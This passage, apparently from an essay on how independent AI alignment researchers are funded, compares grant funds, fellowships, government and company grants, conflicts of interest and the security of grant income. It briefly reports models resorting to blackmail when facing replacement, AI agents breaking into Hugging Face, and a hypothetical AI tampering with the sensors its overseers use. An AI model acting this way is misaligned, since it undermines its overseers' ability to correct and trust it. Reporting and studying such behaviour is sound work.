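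The fund's 2026 main round closed to applications on 22 April and announced its recommendations on 30 September, with payment due by the end of the year. Ashkie defends this schedule by saying that speculation grants exist to speed things up, and that the people who make them approved more than $8 million in April and May. Those grants help the applicants who win them, but the main round runs only once a year and takes five months to decide, so it remains a poor source of income for somebody who has to pay rent.

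Lightcone Commons initially planned to hold funding rounds every three months. A commenter calculated that applicants would wait two to five months and said this was slower than other large funders. Habryka replied that the fixed deadline applied only to the first round and that direct grants would be much faster. He hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions taking two to three weeks on average, and would be surprised if the platform did not become the fastest funder of its size. The second round was due to close in mid-December, about a month earlier than originally planned, which is encouraging. But the Long-Term Future Fund also promised quick decisions before applications piled up, so a few busy rounds will be a better test of the platform's speed.

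### Conflicts of interest

People who understand alignment research well enough to judge it usually work in the field, so they often know the applicants or compete with them. In 2025 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a Main track recommender in a round whose recommendations included $1.6 million for MIRI. Only $46,000 of that came from the Main track, and the rest from the Freedom track, where he was not a recommender. These figures show little sign of self-dealing, but they don't rule out influence, since recommenders discuss applications and adjust their curves as they go.

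Roles overlap more at Lightcone Commons. Habryka runs the platform, evaluates applications on it, and heads the nonprofit behind it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million for that nonprofit in 2025. Caleb Parikh is an evaluator and has led both funds that contributed about $2 million each. Habryka's safeguard is that donors keep control of their money and can usually read the evaluators' arguments with one another, so they can ignore any evaluator whose judgement looks biased. Applicants can't read those arguments, so a researcher may never find out that they lost out to an evaluator's friend.

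The 2% fee creates a different conflict, because evaluators earn more when donors like their recommendations. If all of the $45 million went through the 15 evaluators, they would earn an average of $60,000 each. The real figure will be lower, because some donors choose projects themselves and some pay reduced fees. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* raises the concern that evaluators will tell donors what they want to hear. Habryka answers that a foundation's staff share a reputation and so have reason to hide one another's mistakes, whereas rival evaluators have reason to point them out. This argument is good when several evaluators know a project, but weaker when only one has read an obscure researcher's drafts, because nobody else is in a position to object.

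On Manifund, regrantors can disclose conflicts of interest in public comments beside their grants. Lauren Mangla, who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, mentioned working for an organisation that had joint projects with Lightcone. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies. They may be good judges of research, but a researcher who went independent to keep a distance from those companies may end up asking their staff for money.

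In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited a panel of nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. Three of the four that it has named, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, were on its list of recipients in 2025. The fund says that the panel cannot approve or veto grants and that the fund's earlier messages wrongly suggested it could. Ashkie acknowledged that the 2026 process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some recommended projects went unfunded as a result.

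### Applicants nobody knows

Delegating to well-connected people favours the researchers they are connected to. Lightcone Infrastructure chose the Lightspeed evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and referees. These connections help evaluators, since someone who has worked with a researcher knows things that no application form can show. A regrantor can also approach a person who would never have applied, as happened with Long. But a researcher in a city with no other alignment researchers gets none of these advantages.

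Lightcone Commons could make this better or worse. Its staff read every application and give it up to five stars, so a stranger gets at least one reading. Evaluators may then ignore any application they like. Mowshowitz plans to skip those outside his main interests, which is sensible given how overloaded the older system was. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules require every recommender to at least glance at every application in the round, whereas on the new platform a stranger with a low staff rating might get no further attention.

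Another approach is to share reviews, so that other donors can find an unknown applicant who impressed one reviewer. Manifund houses grantmaking.ai, a public database of projects and reviews built on this idea. Its first round, which closed in July 2026, gave $1 million from a single donor, Anton Makiievskyi, to 33 of 581 applicants. Reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing from the round. Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from the site, which gave some of those projects another chance at funding without a new application. No second round had been announced by November.

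## Fellowships and grants from AI companies and governments

Researchers unknown to grantmakers can become known by joining a fellowship, which pays them for a few months and gives them an experienced mentor who can later vouch for them to employers and funders. AI companies run some fellowships and provide staff as mentors for others. Companies and governments also make research grants, but most of these suit universities better than independent researchers.

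### Mentored fellowships

The mentors at MATS come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and various research groups. Anthropic and OpenAI also run their own fellowships. The table compares the terms MATS offered for its winter 2027 cohort with those of Anthropic and OpenAI (2026). Anthropic's stipend is the one it advertised for cohorts starting in May and July 2026.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
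|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, with a possible extension | 4 months | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
| Pay | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week | Monthly stipend |
| Computing | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work, $8,000 for other work | About $15,000 a month | API credits and other support |
| Expected output | Research plan and a presentation | Something public, such as a paper | Paper, benchmark or dataset |

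The Anthropic, MATS and OpenAI fellowships all put research ability ahead of credentials. Anthropic does not require a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning, and MATS also welcomes technical researchers who are new to machine learning. OpenAI requires references, which someone who has worked alone may struggle to find.

These fellowships pay well but are short. An Anthropic fellow earns about $67,000 in four months, or two-thirds of what the Long-Term Future Fund typically paid for a year. MATS pays between $17,000 and $18,000 over twelve weeks, plus free housing and meals. At $3 an hour per chip, the Anthropic fellowship's computing budget would keep about seven powerful chips running continuously, far more than most people on small grants can afford.

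Although company employees mentor the fellows, the fellows get limited access to the companies' own systems. OpenAI's fellows can use its models through the API, the interface it sells to outside developers, but cannot use its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with public interfaces and open-source models. These limits rule out most research on unreleased models or on how the companies train them. They probably make publication easier, though, because fellows cannot reveal company secrets they never saw.

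In its call for the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS said that over 80% of fellows get a 6 to 12 month extension with continued funding and mentorship. Fellows once had to raise the money for an extension themselves, halfway through the programme. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* said that funders would probably ask for an endorsement from the fellow's mentor and usually defer to it.

A mentor's endorsement could help a fellow who has a good result but does not want to publish it, because the mentor meets the fellow every week and can tell a funder that the work is strong. However, many mentors work for AI companies, and a fellow who thinks a finding would help those companies build more powerful models may not want to show it to one of their employees.

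The programmes mostly aim for public results. MATS is the most flexible: it requires a research plan midway and a presentation at the end, but a paper or blog post is optional. Its fellows have still co-authored more than 150 papers, according to its summer 2026 call for applications. Anthropic says that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from the fellowship. An earlier version of its call said that over 80% of previous fellows had produced papers. The share may have fallen because recent fellows are still writing, or because Anthropic changed what it counts, so the figures don't show how often fellows hold results back.

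Anthropic also seems comfortable publicising research on attacks. Some of its fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that move money on a blockchain. Anthropic says this demonstrates that AI can now carry out such attacks at a profit. The public calls for applications describe no alternative for a fellow whose main result should stay private, although a mentor could presumably agree to a different output.

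### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. It started with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, which brought the total to £27 million.

The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, or about 7% of applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged £450,000, for a total of £27 million. Even the smallest would have paid one researcher for about eight months at the Long-Term Future Fund's typical rate, so grant size did not rule out people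 working alone.

The eligibility rules were more of a problem. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with a university, nonprofit or company for the length of the grant, which excluded independent researchers and most PhD students (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). Yet in the same document, the institute told independent researchers they were welcome. It said it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money, but elsewhere promised only to consider such matches case by case. Independent researchers could also join someone else's project as paid consultants. The institute published its totals by institution, so they do not show how many independent researchers applied or won grants.

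Applicants described their problem and their approach in up to 500 words. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve the proposal with a research sponsor, an expert who advised them but had no vote on the result. This is far more attention than the Long-Term Future Fund could give an applicant it didn't know. But applicants who missed the shortlist got no individual feedback, and the institute warned that people without a record of successful work in the field were less likely to win.

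The institute pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones, which is hard for people living on savings. It considers a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. It also expects calls with the sponsor, typically every month, and a final report on the findings.

The institute said any restrictions on publication would depend on the project and the source of its money, and told applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. It accepted code, simulations and prototypes as well as papers. However, one of its five selection criteria was whether a proposal was "actionable", which included how the applicants planned to share or apply their findings. A grantee could perhaps have arranged to keep a sensitive result private, but would have had to raise the issue early, since the funding agreement was typically not negotiable.

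Recipients own any intellectual property they create, but they give the project a free worldwide licence to use it and to pass that right on to others. The licence doesn't oblige the institute to share anything with Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft, but those companies help pay for the project. A researcher who wanted to keep a result away from AI companies would have had good reason to ask about the licence before signing.

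One of the funded projects, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, could easily produce a capabilities externality. They are studying a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict and steer what a model learns. They will also test whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance, which would be such an externality.

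When the AI Security Institute announced the grants, it planned to open another round in the summer of 2026. It now says on the website of *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but that it expects to run more academic grant programmes. Its earlier Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities and nonprofits, according to the institute's *Grants*. If future programmes follow that model, independent researchers will again need a university or nonprofit to host them.

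### Smaller grants and credits

In 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. That August, it offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on such models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Recipients use the credits on Tinker, the company's service for training models further. The maximum award is more than five times the computing budget in the example of a $100,000 year, but the credits cannot cover living expenses such as rent.

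Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* asked only for a one-page summary, CVs, contact details and, where applicable, organisational details. The company promised to review proposals within a week of the deadline and give successful applicants up to six months of model access, with regular check-ins. It favoured methods that other people could easily implement and reproduce, which is a sensible criterion but hard for private research to meet.

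FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, makes grants to academics and independent researchers from $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave it. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* explains that the organisation does not take applications because it has too little time to evaluate them, and considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record. Independent researchers are eligible, but the four grants FAR.AI lists all went to researchers at universities.

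The AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million, began in October 2023 with money from several philanthropists and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. In its first round, the fund approached researchers itself and planned to publish their results on its website, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It paid only for research on models that companies had already deployed.

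The AI Safety Fund opened a second round, for cybersecurity research, to applications. Its *RFP* (2024) invited independent researchers, universities, nonprofits and companies to apply for $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year. The fund preferred open release of the results but allowed applicants to justify limited access where release could cause harm. Applicants also had to say how they would handle unexpected dangerous findings.

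These are the clearest terms for sensitive results of any programme here, and they suggest that a funder can plan for such results without giving up openness. Applicants also needed a plan for getting feedback from other researchers, so the work was not private by default. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund chose 11 recipients, all organisations, from more than 100 proposals and gave them over $5 million in total. These grants were large by the standards of funding for one person. The fund is keeping its remaining money for narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

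### Company money and the choice of topics

Company money could bias alignment research without anyone falsifying a result. Companies favour safety work that helps with their products, so researchers who want company funding, computing power or jobs have reason to propose such work. Over time, fewer people study questions whose answers companies might not like, such as whether they should stop training larger models.

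Anthropic's fellowship leaves room for this kind of influence. Its mentors pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. This may be a good way to train people, since an experienced mentor probably knows of better problems than a newcomer, but it also means that a fellow spends four months on a question that an Anthropic employee already thought worth asking. Over 35% of past fellows went on to work at Anthropic full-time. MATS has let applicants propose their own projects, although it warned that this route was likely to be more selective.

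Thinking Machines gives researchers a wider choice of topics. Most of its suggestions concern open-weight models, which it has an interest in making safe enough to release. But it also asks how much harm such models could do in the worst case, and welcomes proofs that some safeguards cannot last. Either could produce an argument against releasing a model. The company says its list is not exhaustive, so researchers could also apply with ideas it might not welcome.

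Another worry is that companies might fund outsiders instead of doing safety work themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that it had dissolved two safety teams. The timing is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, since it must have started preparing the programme earlier. The loss of the teams matters more, because fellows without internal access cannot do the same work as employees who had it.

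The usual reply to worries about bias is that someone other than the company can choose the projects. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only lets the project fund more proposals that experts have already reviewed.

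Applicants are unlikely to have chosen their topics to please OpenAI, because full applications were due in October 2025, about four months before OpenAI announced its contribution. The funded projects also cover subjects that are not closely related to OpenAI's products, such as economics and cognitive science.

The rules still gave funders a part in the selection. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder in the coalition could review and score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic was already a member when applications opened. This does not show that Anthropic or any other company changed a decision, and a funder may reasonably want to check what it is paying for. But OpenAI's assurance covers only its own money, so it cannot settle whether other funders influenced the selection.

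People other than the funders can also have conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's expert advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won one of the grants. The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and a panel separate from the research sponsors assessed the full proposals. These precautions are reasonable, but outsiders cannot check how well they worked in a particular case.

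The AI Safety Fund shows how a grant programme can become less independent of industry. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. The 2024 call for proposals said that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticising them would not disqualify a proposal. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, began to manage the fund directly. The Forum may be just as fair, but applicants who want to criticise its members now have to trust it more.

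Even when Meridian chose the recipients, the fund's scope limited what they could study. The first round supported only research on deployed models, so somebody working on the theory of future AI systems could not get a grant. An independent panel can stop a company from favouring its friends, but it can only choose among projects on topics the fund covers. The Alignment Project does better because its priorities are broad and it accepts both theory and experiments.

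The published results give some reason for optimism. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or had conflicting goals. The result embarrasses the industry, and Anthropic uses it to advertise the fellowship. However, Anthropic presents itself as taking AI risk seriously, so evidence of risk may help its reputation. A paper arguing that Anthropic's own safeguards were inadequate would be a harder test. Comparing the topics and conclusions of company-funded researchers with those of similar researchers on other grants would be even more informative.

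Independent researchers who prefer to avoid company money may not always know when they are taking it. People who applied to the Alignment Project in 2025 could see that Anthropic was a backer, but they had no way of knowing that OpenAI would join later, before the institute announced the grants.

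## How secure the income is

Independent researchers rarely have more than a year's funding secured, whoever pays them. A guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund was often keen to support people for about six months while they tried alignment research, at roughly 70% of what they could earn in industry. The share could reach 100% for someone who could otherwise earn $50,000, and was lower for someone who could earn $300,000.

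How secure this income is depends on how often funders renew their grants. Funders don't seem to publish renewal rates, and one person who asked the fund's managers about renewals had seen few second or third grants to individuals. The made-up figures below show a researcher's chance of getting through three years without a refusal, assuming each decision is independent of the others.

| Length of each grant | Renewals needed | Chance if funders renew 70% of grants | Chance if funders renew 90% |
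|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5 | 17% | 59% |
| One year | 2 | 49% | 81% |
| Three years | 0 | 100% | 100% |

In practice, renewal decisions aren't independent. A researcher who has already won two renewals probably has better odds of a third, and a shortage of money lowers everyone's odds at once. But a researcher on short grants has a large chance of a funding gap even if nine out of ten renewals succeed.

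### Gaps between grants

In 2023 one researcher used a two-month grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to find out whether independent work suited them. They loved it, and after a month they applied for money to continue from Lightspeed Grants, which turned them down. They signed up with a food delivery service to pay the rent while waiting for other funders, and hoped to win prize money in a machine learning contest.

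Abram Demski lost a salaried job when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) closed its agent foundations team, which worked on the basic theory of systems that pursue goals. Discussions about the closure, and then applications for grants and jobs, took up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year. When Demski wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), a little over a month after the job ended, no funding was secured. Demski opened a page on Patreon, where supporters make regular payments, but did not expect it to become a main source of income.

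A person in Japan whom Christiano used to fund gave up after trying for four years to become an alignment researcher. *I'm leaving AI alignment* adds that a second fund also turned them down, and that they then knew of no other promising source of money and no alignment organisation that would hire a remote worker.

People are more likely to write about their finances when they are looking for money or giving up, so we can't infer from these accounts how common long gaps are. Wentworth's happy description of the same life is just as real. But the accounts of gaps do show that research suffers before the money runs out, because researchers spend the last months of a grant looking for the next one.

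Employees in many countries also get a pension, sick pay and parental leave, and in the US usually health insurance. A researcher on a grant has to pay for these or go without. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn has the impression that women are especially reluctant to work on grants, which would make the field's gender balance even worse. Hobbhahn stresses that this is anecdotal.

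The obvious alternative to relying on grants is a job, but getting one becomes harder with time. One researcher with a year or two of funding argued that the first grant was fairly easy to get, but that nobody had a plan for what came after it, apart from a job at a big AI company. A newcomer may need a year of study before they can do a useful one-year project, and after two years away they may struggle to return to their old career. A funder can see a one-year grant as a cheap experiment, but the person who resigned to take it is risking much more.

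### The case for longer grants

An Effective Altruism Forum reader with an established career, who was considering living on grants, suggested that some organisation should offer independent researchers something like academic tenure. The organisation would pay them for many years and let them choose their own questions.

Long-term funding would let people start on problems that might take three years to produce results. It would save the time they now spend on applications and make the work possible for more people with children or mortgages. It would also make dangerous results easier to keep private, because a researcher with four months of funding left needs something to show, while one with three years left can withhold a result and start on something else.

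Pure mathematics gives some encouragement for secure funding, since mathematicians with permanent jobs clearly don't all stop working. By one commenter's count, French mathematicians have won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the United States, which has five times as many people. The commenter credits France's large number of secure, publicly funded posts, though the country's selective schools may explain some of this too.

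Alignment researchers have no test of progress comparable to checking a proof in mathematics, so a funder who offers someone five years of support on the strength of a few good forum posts could easily be wrong. At $100,000 a year, the mistake would cost $500,000, enough to give ten people a six-month trial each. An alignment researcher who opposes government funding fears a worse outcome than wasted money, in which most people in the field do useless work and come to define success, and good researchers struggle to find each other or win grants. That argument was about large sums given out by people who can't judge the work, but tenure has a similar risk because it keeps weak researchers in the field for longer.

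The other difficulty is a lack of supervision. A grantee in Oxford asked the Long-Term Future Fund for about £40,000 to cover six months and received all of it at once. The grantee reported being unable to write for months, and said the only consequence of producing nothing by Christmas would be losing future grants. A manager or colleague might have noticed and helped. Someone in the same position with five years of funding could lose much more time. For this reason, some people in the field like short grants as a bridge to a job but don't want a large share of researchers to work alone for long.

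The objections are good reasons not to give newcomers five years of funding, but they apply less to someone who has already done two years of strong work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's large awards to Wentworth and two others suggest that a few established people can already get this kind of support. For everyone else, a notice period might provide much of the benefit at a lower cost. If a fund made one-year grants of $100,000, refused 30% of renewals, and paid each person it refused another $25,000 to cover three months of job hunting, each grant would cost an average of $7,500 more.

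### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A funder can only promise several years of support if its own donors will still be there. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ended when the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. By then the fund had given away $132 million, including about $32 million for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. These figures come from an automated summary and may be rough. If they are about right, the fund gave almost as much to AI safety in less than a year as the Long-Term Future Fund gave to all its causes in nine years.

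People with grants that the fund had promised but not paid could no longer count on the money. Those who had already received their grants might have had a year's income in the bank that they were afraid to spend, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can often sue to recover payments made before it failed.

Other funders rescued some FTX grantees. In *New roles on my team*, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recalls starting in the autumn of 2022 and soon working full-time on what they call bailout grants, until about late January 2023. It is unclear how many individuals got their money replaced, or how much of it. The rescue must also have slowed grantmaking for people with no connection to FTX, since Open Philanthropy had very few staff working on technical AI safety and one of them was busy with the bailout.

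### The shortage of 2023

In 2021 Wentworth described a field with more money than good projects. In July 2023 Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that this had reversed within a month or two. Lightspeed Grants had received far more promising applications than it could fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which was paying for Wentworth's own work, was short of money. Wentworth relied mostly on word of mouth, but the funds' own statements support the claim.

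The Long-Term Future Fund responded by holding back roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had met its standard for funding. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* describes this measure as temporary. In September, one of the fund's managers estimated the shortfall at $450,000 a month for the next six months. At $100,000 per person-year, that would have supported 54 people for those six months, although not all would have worked on alignment.

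FTX was only part of the cause. Open Philanthropy and EA Funds had decided to become more independent of each other, so Open Philanthropy stopped giving directly to the Long-Term Future Fund and offered to match other people's donations instead, up to $3.5 million. Meanwhile, it planned to increase its total giving across all causes from $650 million to $700 million. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, had money for AI safety but too few staff to assess every plausible application, so independent researchers suffered from its staff shortage as well as the small funds' lack of money.

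Some researchers still found it hard to get funding in August 2024, when Demski was looking for money. Late that year, *A qualitative case for LTFF* argued that the Long-Term Future Fund was one of very few organisations able to fund early-stage safety researchers outside the major AI companies. The argument was part of an appeal for donations, but the 2023 shortage had shown how much individuals depended on one small fund.

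### Donations from AI wealth

By 2026 the main question was how to spend a great deal of new money. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) that the organization had directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. He then told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that wealth from AI companies might add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy.

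The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Donors giving away 10% of this each year would give $37 billion, which Berger rounds up. Berger compares this to four or five Gates Foundations, but the money would be spread across every cause from malaria to animal welfare. If 5% of it went to AI safety, the field's funding would roughly double from its 2026 level.

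Anthropic has since listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares. Many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a researcher whose grant ends this winter will probably get little of this money in time.

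Much of the money expected from Anthropic's donors may never arrive. An Anthropic employee has pointed out that the founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes. Berger told Smith that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. Many of these donors may also prefer other causes.

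The same Anthropic employee expected the donors to be significantly biased in Anthropic's favour. Those who believe that Anthropic makes the world safer will naturally find research based on that assumption more convincing.

### What a fall in AI valuations would do

Chen asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. A fall of that size would cut the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. That is still around twelve times what funders expected to spend on AI safety in 2026, so in principle the field could still have plenty of money after a crash.

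Donors who have just lost most of their wealth may stop giving for a while, and a fall in the value of AI companies would hit the main donors at the same time. Both Moskovitz and Tallinn have invested in AI companies, although a spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna said that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its share of OpenAI. A researcher who applies to four funds to spread the risk may therefore still depend on the value of AI companies for all four. Jobs at AI companies, the usual fallback, would become scarcer at the same time.

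The link between AI company valuations and safety funding also creates a conflict of interest. TNW cites Redwood Research, a nonprofit that received $36 million from Coefficient and that OpenAI brought in to analyse how its AI agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face. If such outside scrutiny seriously damaged confidence in AI companies, it would also shrink the fortunes that fund it. Few researchers are likely to soften a finding to protect share prices, but the conflict will grow as more of the money comes from those shares.

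A crash could leave researchers short of income even if it mattered little for the world as a whole. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that it might not matter much, because AI would probably be advancing more slowly and safety funding would be worth less. Slower progress would also leave more time for theoretical work that takes years, which needs patient funders. A crash might also put off new donors by making people who had warned about AI look like alarmists.

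Funders can prepare by selling shares early and keeping enough cash to cover a year or two of grants. Money that donors have already moved into a charity and invested elsewhere is much safer than a pledge of shares. The next crash would therefore probably be less sudden than FTX's bankruptcy, and researchers would have little reason to fear having to return past grants.

### Whether the money reaches individuals

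Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year, or between $17 million and $33 million each. To spend that on individual researchers at $100,000 a year, each grantmaker would have to find, assess and pay between 170 and 330 people, which is far more work than making one $20 million grant to an organisation.

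The career advice charity 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that the shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new money for years. Some large funders are responding by looking for people who can build organisations. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the leader of one funder's AI policy team advertises for recruiters to headhunt founders and offers $5,000 for a successful referral.

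Coefficient's Project Tailwind, launched in 2026, is the largest example. It offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, with more for exceptional teams. Two million dollars could pay for 20 person-years of independent research. Such support for founders is a marked change from a few years ago. One grantmaker in the field said then that new organisations, especially those with young founders, often brought complications that grants for study or career changes did not, so the same person might have won a grant to retrain but been refused one to start a group.

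New organisations should still help many independent researchers by creating jobs. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, for example, is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute that aims to employ 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by that September. Even 30 would be close to the number of people the Long-Term Future Fund could have supported at a time. These jobs should help people who became independent because nobody would hire them more than researchers whose agenda no organisation shares, who would have to change topic or become managers.

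Anthropic's employees could be more useful to independent researchers, since a donor with $200,000 to give doesn't need to find a $20 million project. But many will give through charitable accounts, so a researcher will usually still need a fiscal sponsor or a platform such as Manifund. Researchers will also need to get these donors' attention, and one charity director told KSL that everyone who has the donors' phone numbers will soon be asking for a share.

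## What funders reward and how it shapes published research

Funders who are short of time and have never met the applicant tend to favour legible research, whose quality an outsider can judge quickly, for example from a benchmark result or a conference paper. Even a funder who never asks for such work encourages it by letting grants run out.

Suppose a researcher has a six-month grant and the next funding decision takes two months. The researcher must apply by the end of month four. Writing up takes perhaps a month, so the results have to be ready by the end of month three. A project that first shows results in month five comes too late for the application, even if it is the researcher's best idea. With a one-year grant and the same delays, the researcher has nine months to get results. Nobody seems to have measured how often people choose projects for this reason, although Christiano's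 grantee in Japan regretted chasing early results.

### Wentworth's selection argument

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that this pressure has shaped the whole field. Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to the drunk man in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. In Wentworth's view, they work on easy problems instead of ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

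In Wentworth's main example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a human judge can find the truth. He produces some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks that Bob has made no progress on anything that matters, and that funders can easily see his results but have trouble judging whether they matter.

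The made-up numbers below show how strong this effect could be. Of 100 researchers, half start on hard problems and half on easier ones. Each year, 10% of those who started on hard problems and 70% of those who started on easier ones have results. The fund renews 90% of the researchers with results and 30% of those without, regardless of which problem they chose.

| | Working on hard problems | Working on easier problems | Share on hard problems |
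|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one renewal | 18 | 36 | 33% |
| After two renewals | 6 | 26 | 20% |
| After three renewals | 2 | 19 | 11% |

This can happen even if the fund and the researchers are honest and have no bias towards easy problems. With the same numbers, a researcher's chance of renewal falls from 90% to 30% if they keep a discovery private, unless the fund hears about it some other way.

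Wentworth also gives a psychological explanation. Carol, a third researcher, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide the failures they need to learn from. She briefly wonders how to manage without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for example by telling herself that a simplified version of the problem is still useful.

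He also applies the selection argument to AI companies. In his example, a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI first, and also needs a safety strategy, consults two experts. One thinks alignment is so difficult that nobody should be racing, and the other's views are arguably compatible with a race. The chief executive adopts the second expert's views and bases the company's safety work on them.

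The selection argument seems to me the strongest of the three, because it depends only on funders seeing results more easily than importance. The account of Carol is much harder to test. Wentworth says that someone who has flinched from a hard problem will always find a new rationalisation when argued out of the old one, so nothing Carol could say in her defence would count as evidence against his account.

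Wentworth assumes that the easier work is worthless, but none of this shows that it is. He links to arguments he and others have made elsewhere, and acknowledges that under the selection model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

### The case for easier problems

Two LessWrong users reviewed *The Field of AI Alignment* about a year later and disagreed. One gave it minus four points, saying that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation of solvable problems. This reviewer also thought the post was wrong about the technical background of researchers at MATS. In the reviewer's view, most work in any field is poor, but a few people do good work despite bad incentives. The other reviewer gave the post plus four and found its account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers could do great work by following their curiosity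 without aiming directly at the whole problem.

An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, also objected. The organiser shares some of his worries and wants more theory, but listed several kinds of mainstream work that seem valuable, including research on debate, which Bob was doing, and demonstrations of alarming AI behaviour. Such demonstrations probably influence policy more than a long theoretical essay does. I think the best point on this side came from a theorist the organiser quoted, who said that turning an idea into an experiment is one of the main ways researchers find out they are wrong. A funder who asks for tangible results may therefore be asking for something a careful researcher would want anyway.

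One of Wentworth's allies conceded that the field would eventually solve the real problems through many people each working on whatever was tractable, but expected this to take far too long. If so, much of the disagreement is about how much time is left. But a short deadline also counts against working on hard problems, because someone who starts with no idea how to proceed may well have no results by then.

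Another reader doubted that researchers flinch from hard problems, because the community rewards people who point out new difficulties or give new arguments that a problem is hard. Someone replied that a few years earlier, people had openly said that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat, so they would look for funding for something vaguely related. They could both be right, because a forum post that identifies a new difficulty can make its author's reputation, but the author then has to spend years trying to overcome it and may have nothing to show for them.

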